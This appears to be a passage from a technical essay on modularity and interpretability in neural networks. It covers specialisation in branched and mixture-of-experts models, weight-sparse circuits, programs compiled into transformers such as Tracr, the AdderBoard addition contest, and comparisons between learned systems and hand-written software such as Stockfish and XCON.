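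InceptionV1 has branches much deeper in the network. In one layer, all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related neurons are in a branch with 96 of 480. The probability of the second result occurring by chance is below 1 in 10²⁰, too low to be explained by researchers picking one striking pattern out of many. But these branches also process larger areas of the image than their neighbours, which could favour curves. Voss and colleagues argue that this can't be the only cause, because the neighbouring layers specialise in different things. Branches in AlexNet's later layers showed no clear pattern.

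The division may also exist without branches. Voss and colleagues analysed the early connections of a network with no branches in its first two layers and found that the largest difference in how neurons connected was between colour and black and white. On this evidence, branches make an existing division easier to see and help determine where it forms. AlexNet's branches also resemble the extreme case in Béna and Goodman's experiment, because they have no connections between them for two layers.

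In each layer of a mixture-of-experts language model, a small learned router selects a few experts, which are alternative MLP blocks, to process each token. Studies of two models from 2024 differ on what the experts specialise in. Mistral's researchers found no clear division by topic in Mixtral, which uses two of eight experts for each token. The router's choices followed the form of the text more closely. For example, it often sent the indentation in code to the same experts. OLMoE's developers found that its experts, eight of which are used for each token out of 64, specialised both by subject area and by particular tokens. The models differ in the number and size of their experts and in how they were trained, so the comparison does not show which of these differences explains the results.

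Developers usually add a penalty that makes the router use all experts about equally. Without it, an expert with a small early lead could receive most of the tokens, improve fastest and leave the others unused. But some topics are more common in text than others, so the penalty can also discourage a simple division into one expert per subject.

### Competition between groups of neurons

Competition doesn't require a separate router. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided one layer of an image classifier into groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest total activity could pass its output on. The method turns the groups' activities into shares and adds a routing loss:

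routing loss = average entropy of each image's shares − entropy of the average shares

Entropy measures how evenly something is spread. With four groups, the possible extremes are:

| How images use the groups | Entropy per image | Entropy of average use | Routing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image uses all groups equally | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Every image uses the same group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each image uses one group, and all groups are equally busy | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

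Only the last arrangement reduces the loss. The loss contains no information about what the images show.

On photographs from 100 classes, accuracy was 57.8 per cent with competition and 58.8 per cent without it. Mutual information, which measures how much the choice of group reveals about the class, rose from 0.04 to 0.65, out of a possible 1.39. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, used the same group about three times as often as they would by chance. A learned router did about as well with four groups, but with 16 groups its accuracy fell to 51.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for competition.

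The ablations are less impressive. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned every class to the group it used most, removed each group and measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Layer | Training | Loss on the group's own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Second | Competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Third | Ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
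| Third | Competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

In the second layer, competition halved the damage to other classes but hardly changed the difference, despite the large rise in mutual information. The third layer gives much stronger evidence that groups came to do different work.

Competition also worked better in later layers. In the same set of runs, it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in the first fully connected layer but raised accuracy slightly in the second and third. Early features, such as edges, are useful for most classes, so forcing each image to use only a quarter of them removes information needed to classify it. This agrees with Shi, Ouyang and Qian's result, in which the first layer stayed shared.

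Each group was also usable alone only if the groups competed throughout training. When all of them stayed active during training with the routing loss, their activities still came to reflect the class of the image. But accuracy fell sharply when only the strongest group was active, because groups trained together had come to depend on one another.

### Imposing structure during training

A more forceful option is to reward separation in the weights themselves. Filan and colleagues had already tried this in 2021, and produced more clusterable networks with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested whether such networks also specialise more. They divided layers into groups in advance and rewarded training for increasing

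C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

With two groups, random weights give a C of about 0.5. The best division found in an ordinary image classifier had a C of only 0.6. When training included the reward, a small transformer solved modular addition with almost no weight between groups.

In an image classifier trained with the reward, the groups specialised in different classes, but so did the groups in a classifier trained without it. In a Gemma language model trained on chemistry questions, groups hardly specialised under either method, and the version with the reward performed worse. Separating the connections again did not guarantee that the groups would have different functions.

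The reward did shrink circuits. In the image classifier, circuits for single classes had on average 61 per cent more weights without the reward than with it. Only 1,024 of the classifier's 271,424 weights ran between groups, so deleting those connections cannot account for the difference, and training must have rearranged the computation. The smaller circuits would give a researcher less to examine, even though the groups did not correspond to tasks any better.

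Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets developers decide what each part of a network will learn. For selected examples, a mask sets the gradient to zero outside a chosen part. If developers route all the examples of one skill to one expert, only that expert's weights change on those examples. Golechha and colleagues note that a user could then remove the skill by removing the expert. But someone has to identify the skill and label examples of it before training. The mask also doesn't control which other parts may later use what the expert learned, so developers still need ablations to check that the skill is confined to that expert.

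In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed connections without assigning jobs to parts of the network. They trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar loss on general text. Ablating a circuit severely damaged performance on its task even though the rest of the network was intact, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Requiring higher accuracy from a circuit made it larger.

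With so few connections, even single weights can be easier to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights passed its tests, far more than in ordinary models. It also reports a large fraction for all weights, but that includes the zeros, which need no explanation, so the figure for non-zero weights is more informative.

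The 16-fold comparison matches models by loss, not by the computing power needed to reach it. A weight that must stay zero can't help reduce the loss, so a sparse model must be larger to make up for the missing connections. Zeros also save little time on hardware designed for dense matrices. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with linear maps called bridges that translate activity between them. This could let researchers use a sparse model to study a dense one, if the translation preserves the mechanism as well as the output.

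### The same picture from different networks

Training can also produce internal structure that is worse than the output suggests. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls such structure fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if a network stores one underlying idea in several disconnected pieces, as the network that learned addition twice did. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other.

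Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture by converting a pixel's position into its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose their favourite pictures and the site generated variations. The researchers then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the network trained to draw the same skull, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that did not match its parts. Two networks can therefore give the same output but differ in how easily people can modify or build on them.

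The search process may explain the difference. Picbreeder users kept whatever looked interesting rather than aiming for a skull from the start, so an early symmetrical shape could survive and become the basis of many later pictures. This resembles modularly varying goals more than training on a fixed target.

There are good reasons to doubt that large models are equally fractured. A network that draws one picture never has to handle a new case, so separate fragments don't hurt its performance. A language model trains on trillions of tokens, and training builds a mechanism faster when it helps with many of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, reused its feature for adding 6 and 9 in journal references. But this is a single example, and the duplicated addition circuits show that reuse can fail. Testing the hypothesis in a language model would require finding one skill in several contexts and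 checking whether changing it in one changes it in the others.

### Conditions in ordinary language-model training

Most language models meet only some of the conditions that encouraged specialisation in these experiments:

| Condition | Ordinary language-model training |
|---|---|
| Tasks that differ clearly | Partly: code, arithmetic and conversation differ, but share grammar and facts |
| Goals that change while keeping their parts | Weakly: each batch mixes many tasks, and training averages over them |
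| Scarce neurons | Partly: large models have many neurons, but even more features to represent |
| Little communication between parts | No: every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream |
| A cost for long connections | No |
| A penalty that sets weak weights to zero | Usually no: weight decay shrinks weights in proportion to their size |
| Separate branches or competing groups | Mainly in mixture-of-experts models |

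The conditions for specialisation that language models meet mostly concern the data, while those they lack mostly concern communication between parts of the network. Training on text pushes neurons to respond to different things, but the shared residual stream puts little pressure on groups of neurons to become independent. This fits the finding that the most important neurons differ between domains even though tasks share most heads and MLP blocks. Mixture-of-experts models also keep the residual stream, so even an expert that handles only computer code can depend on what every earlier layer has added to that stream.

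## Learned circuits compared with hand-written programs

Software engineers usually write source code and compile it into a binary that a processor runs. Olah, in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares a trained network to a binary that never had source code, because training turns an objective directly into weights. In this analogy, the architecture corresponds to the processor, and features correspond to variables. Olah suspects that any interesting network is harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel. One way to test how far the analogy holds is to write a program by hand for a task that a network has learned, then compare the program with the network.

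### Curve detectors written by hand

*Curve Circuits* tests its account of how InceptionV1's curve detectors work with a small Python program that fills in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in artificial curve detectors. Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, that the circuit has around 50,000 weights and that the person who set them did not look at the original weights.

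The program can be short because the ten detectors are almost rotated copies of one another, as are many of the neurons that feed them. Shah estimates that this cuts the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. A programmer would write one detector and a loop over the angles. InceptionV1 uses the same weights at every position in the image but not at every angle, so the network had to learn each orientation separately, and the resulting solutions were nearly the same.

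On clean synthetic curves, the hand-coded neurons respond much like the learned ones across a range of sizes and orientations. Photographs are a harder test. According to Shah, the hand-coded neurons, unlike the learned ones, were not robust to colours and textures. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, that putting the hand-coded neurons into the network "(mostly)" recovered its original performance, but he gives no figure. One of the problems he lists is to measure how much performance such neurons can recover, for instance if they also handle colour.

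The rewrite also covered only the detectors that researchers had noticed. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that researchers had missed when they studied neurons one at a time. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable helped represent interpretable features.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

A compiler can set a transformer's weights. Weiss and colleagues proposed the programming language RASP in 2021 to describe what a transformer computes. The main steps in a RASP program are elementwise steps, which treat each position separately, and selection steps, which use a yes-or-no rule to decide which positions each position draws on. Lindner and colleagues then built a compiler, described in *Tracr* (2023), that turns elementwise steps into MLP weights and selection rules into attention weights.

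Take a program that counts how often the current token has occurred so far. An attention head can't count directly, because it takes an average, but a marker at the start of the text gets round this:

1. Each position writes its token into the residual stream, with one coordinate for each possible token.
2. A head attends equally to every earlier or current position with the same token, and also to the start marker.
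3. The value it collects is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. If the token has occurred n times, the head's output is 1/(n + 1).
4. An MLP block, working as a lookup table, converts 1/(n + 1) into n.

For the text x a x b x, this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | x | b | x |
| Positions attended to, with the marker | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Output of the head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
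| Count from the MLP block | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The stream needs ten numbers: one for each of the four tokens (including the marker), one for the head's output and one for each count from 1 to 5. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that compiled variables must lie at right angles to one another, so anyone who knows the layout can read the count directly from the stream.

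Nothing in training requires such a layout. A trained model could store the count as a single number, drop whatever the answer doesn't need, and let rarely used variables overlap. Researchers have tried to make compiled models more realistic in this respect. The original method compresses the stream into fewer dimensions with a linear projection. A 2024 benchmark of 86 programs instead trains a new network so that swapping an activation has the same effect on the output as swapping the corresponding variable in the program. The algorithm is still known in advance, but the weights look more like those of an ordinary trained model.

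A RASP program proves that a transformer with a certain number of heads and layers can do a task, but training may not find the same method. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns in their programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the similarity varied, and for reversing a string the trained pattern only partly matched the program's.

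### Ten-digit addition with ten weights

The most direct contest between the two approaches has been in addition. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a 2026 competition to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy. It began when he asked two AI coding agents to train such a model. Claude Code returned one with 6,080 weights, and Codex returned one with 1,644. Competitors then entered models in two categories, depending on whether the weights were learned from data or set directly. Each model must produce the answer one digit at a time, and the surrounding code must not contain any arithmetic.

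By mid-April 2026, the smallest model whose weights were set directly, rather than learned, had 10 parameters, and the smallest trained model had 62. Both scored 100 per cent. In *MicroAdder*, the programmer evindor has since claimed a trained model with 57 parameters.

These parameter counts leave out some of the design. Competitors count a weight once no matter how many times the model uses it, and they don't count fixed positional encodings, so a designer can put knowledge about the task into uncounted parts of the model. The label "hand-coded" is also imprecise, since coding agents helped build several entries in that category.

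A designer can choose a solution that depends on an exact value, as an entry with 36 weights does. It uses ALiBi, a method that lowers a position's attention score in proportion to its distance. With a slope of log(10), or about 2.3026, attention falls tenfold with each place further back. This matches the ratio between neighbouring place values in a decimal number, so the attention head can weight each digit by its place value. If the slope were 2.3, the weight on the digit nine places away would be off by 2 per cent relative to the weight on the nearest digit, an error too large for a ten-digit sum. The entry also needs 64-bit arithmetic, presumably because 32-bit numbers hold only about seven significant digits. Gradient descent gets little guidance toward solutions that work only when a number is almost exactly right.

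Papailiopoulos similarly attributes the gap between 10 and 62 weights to the fact that hand-coded models don't need to be discoverable by gradient descent. The size of the gap is less informative than its direction, because several competitors had seen accuracy collapse below about 800 weights, and later entries trained successfully with less than a tenth of that. A better measurement would be how often training succeeds when the ten-weight architecture is started from many random settings.

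*Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a smaller experiment of this kind. With fewer layers and neurons, the network could still learn to add perfectly, but it did so less often and depended more on lucky starting weights. Spare neurons may help training even if the final circuit doesn't need them, because they make it more likely that some pathway starts with useful weights.

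The training data also mattered, because random pairs of numbers almost never produce the longest carries. In 9999999999 + 1, a carry starts in the last column and passes through all the others. For random ten-digit numbers, the chance of this is 0.45 × 0.1⁹, or about one pair in two billion. In MicroAdder, evindor filled 80 per cent of early training with examples heavy in carries and then gradually reduced the share. According to the project's write-up, this raised the proportion of successful random starts from about 10 to 100 per cent, although the write-up lists only one successful start for the 57-weight version.

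### Does training favour small circuits?

Even if training misses the smallest solution, it could still have a tendency towards small ones. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, argues that it does, at least for residual networks, whose layers add to a shared stream as a transformer's do. His circuits consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, so the word has a different meaning here. He considers functions that a circuit can compute to within an error ε using

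number of gates ≤ c × ε^−γ

where c and γ are constants. With γ = 2, halving the error takes four times as many gates. This is the rate at which random sampling, known as the Monte Carlo method, becomes more accurate as samples are added. With γ = 3, it takes eight times as many.

Finding the smallest circuit for a task is normally infeasible, since no known method is much better than trying every possibility. But Jacot proves that when γ is above 2, the functions within a given budget form a convex set, up to a constant factor. This means that a weighted average of two functions in the set needs a budget at most a constant factor larger. In a convex problem, a downhill search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

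He connects this to networks by asking how many weights one could remove. R is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's size times how strongly the output responds to it. In a rough version of his argument, one could delete weights at random and rescale the rest until about R²/ε² remained, and the output would change by only about ε. With R = 10 and a permitted error of 0.1, about 10,000 weights would be enough, whether the network started with a million or a billion. A network with a low R therefore computes something that a small circuit could compute.

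Jacot's proof uses a more complicated measure, and minimising it guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest possible. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, the result could have a million. He has not proved that gradient descent reaches such a solution, and names this as a future goal. Ordinary training does not minimise his measure, so his mathematics describes what a suitable penalty would favour rather than what current training does.

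A short program can require a large circuit. A loop that repeats one step a thousand times takes a few lines of code, but a circuit of gates needs a thousand copies of the step. Jacot points out that small circuits are a poor target for tasks whose running time far exceeds the length of their description.

### From weights back to code

Recurrent networks have a loop, because they apply the same weights at every step. In 2024, Michaud, Tegmark and others used this in MIPS, a method that converts small recurrent networks into Python programs. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers one bit at a time only has to store the carry between steps. MIPS looks for distinct states in the network's activations and gives each one a whole number. It can then tabulate how the current state and input determine the next state and output, and search for a short formula that fits the table. In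 this example, the next carry is 1 if at least two of the three bits (the two input bits and the current carry) are 1.

MIPS found working programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, asked to write programs for the same tasks, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, and both failed on 19. MIPS was working from small networks trained on exact rules, so a success rate of about half suggests that extracting programs automatically from a language model is a long way off.

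Another option is to allow only readable networks. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes how Friedman and colleagues did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs, which are transformers constrained so that gradient descent can train them and a person can then read them as discrete programs. The constraints guarantee a readable program, but they also rule out the overlapping representations that ordinary training uses. Removing most connections, as in weight-sparse transformers, is less restrictive, but a replication titled *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* questions whether the resulting circuits accurately describe what the model does.

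Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover RASP code from compiled weights. The model reproduced more than 30 per cent of the programs exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original. However, the compiler had given every variable its own subspace, so these results are not evidence that the method would work on trained weights.

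### Chess evaluation and computer orders

In all these tasks, someone already knew the right algorithm, but nobody has an exact rule for judging a chess position. The open-source program Stockfish long scored each position its search reached by adding up hand-written terms such as material, pawn structure, mobility and king safety.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network called NNUE, a design that came from computer shogi. In tests, they measured a gain of roughly 80 to 100 rating points, equivalent to scoring between 61 and 64 per cent against the older version. Stockfish 12, released the next month, typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11. The program kept its hand-written evaluation terms for some lopsided positions until the developers removed them in version 16.1, in February 2024.

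Stockfish's network initially trained on scores that Stockfish had calculated by searching with its hand-written evaluation rules. Learning replaced those rules, which were only approximate, but the search is still a hand-written program. In Leela Chess Zero, the network also seems to do some of the looking ahead.

XCON shows how hard it can be to maintain written rules as the world changes. Digital Equipment Corporation used this expert system in the 1980s to check orders for its computers and work out how the parts fitted together. A simplified example of a rule is that an order needs another cabinet if a disk drive has no free slot. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year. The system was becoming harder to modify. An engineer could read any single rule but still had to work out which other rules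 might apply to the same order.

### Narrow routines or general procedures?

A trained network might resemble XCON, with many narrow routines that each cover a few cases. Or it might learn procedures that work on any input of the right kind, as a short program does. Both descriptions fit some of the evidence.

Arithmetic in language models supports the first reading, since many of the neurons involved follow rules that apply only to certain numbers. Small networks trained only to add can also divide the work more finely than a person would. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* found that a one-layer model used different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. In Mistral-7B, a few attention heads in the middle layers control carries, each handling carries of a different length. The model got 2 per cent of 20-digit sums right, and adjusting its activity as it ran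 raised this to 38 per cent.

The rotation method for modular addition supports the second reading, because it works for every pair of numbers. Induction heads also support it, because they work on any tokens, as do the networks that MIPS converted into correct programs, because they had learned general procedures.

Much of the difference comes from whether the architecture can repeat a step. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't carry a digit through an arbitrary number of steps in one pass. It needs either separate mechanisms for different distances or an output format that lets it repeat the step. In AdderBoard, the model receives each digit it has produced as input for the next, and competitors may reverse the digits so that the model produces them in the direction the carry moves. The model can then apply the same rule to every column.

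Shortcuts must also raise the loss on the training data. If long carries almost never occur, a network that fails on them has almost the same loss as one that handles them. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) describes a more precise conjecture, that transformers extend a task to longer inputs when the task has a simple RASP-L program. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP that leaves out operations transformers can represent but hardly learn. The conjecture would explain why copying often generalises better than arithmetic, but it has not been proved.

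Current language models probably have both general procedures and narrow routines. The evidence for general procedures is strongest for simple operations such as matching and copying, while in arithmetic, narrow routines account for more of what researchers have found.

### Interfaces, reuse and repair

A function in a well-written program takes named inputs, returns a result and changes nothing else. Tracr keeps some of this separation by giving each variable its own fixed place, although later layers can still read all the variables. In a trained transformer, variables overlap in the residual stream, and there is no explicit list of the inputs each part reads. People have replaced learned curve detectors with hand-written ones, but they first had to work out what inputs the earlier layers provided and what outputs the later layers needed.

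Programs also reuse a function by calling it from many places. When networks reuse weights, it is often because the architecture requires it, as in image classifiers and recurrent networks. Without such a design, a network may learn the same job several times, as happened with the rotated curve detectors and the two separate adding circuits.

Hand-written programs are easier to edit than trained networks, but the advantage shrinks as the programs grow. When Stockfish's evaluation was hand-written, a developer could change how much an exposed king mattered by editing a few numbers. The same change in a trained evaluation would usually require changing the training data and checking what else had shifted. XCON's engineers could change a rule directly, but they also had to check for side effects.

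### Verification and unusual inputs

Learned circuits and hand-written programs differ most clearly in how they can be verified. A proof that a hand-written adder is correct can cover all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. AdderBoard tests networks on 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases, and requires 99 per cent accuracy to qualify. Only about 0.3 per cent of random pairs involve a carry that passes through three or more columns in a row, so a network could fail on all of those and still qualify. The leading trained models scored 100 per cent, including on the edge cases, but this does not prove that they add every pair correctly.

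It is hard to tell whether an account of a learned circuit is accurate. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* found that faithfulness scores for three published circuits depended heavily on how the experimenter ablated the rest of the model. Under a more precise method, the circuit for indirect object identification was much less faithful than first reported. *Tracr* proposes testing interpretability tools on models compiled from hand-written programs, whose algorithms are known in advance, but acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

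Hand-written programs and learned systems both fail on unusual inputs, but for different reasons. A hand-written program fails on inputs its author did not foresee, as the artificial curve detectors did with colours and textures. A learned system tends to fail on inputs that were rare in its training data, such as long carries. It can also fail outside the range it was trained on. The subtitle of *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* describes "length-based overfitting" even for elementary functions such as copying a string. People can list the cases a written rule covers, but they often have to test a learned system to find its limits.

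### The Bitter Lesson

These difficulties have not stopped learned systems from replacing hand-written ones. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argues that search and learning, which are general methods that use growing computing power, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Most researchers once believed that vision systems needed careful design by hand. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a variant of AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry.

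Rodney Brooks replied the same year in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, so training did not have to discover that principle. They also collected and labelled the data. He added that relying on ever more computation is expensive and harms the environment.

AdderBoard supports Brooks on this point. The record for trained models fell from 6,080 weights to 62 largely because competitors, often with help from AI agents, found better designs. They placed the digits on an arc, made several parts of the model share weights, and chose which sums to train on first. Training still set the final values, but people had already greatly narrowed the possibilities.

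That is consistent with Sutton's claim, which concerns performance on large, open-ended problems as computing power grows. A hand-written program is enough to add two numbers, but no one has written one that can continue arbitrary text as well as a language model does. Stockfish lies between these extremes, and its developers kept the hand-written search because they could state exactly what it should do.
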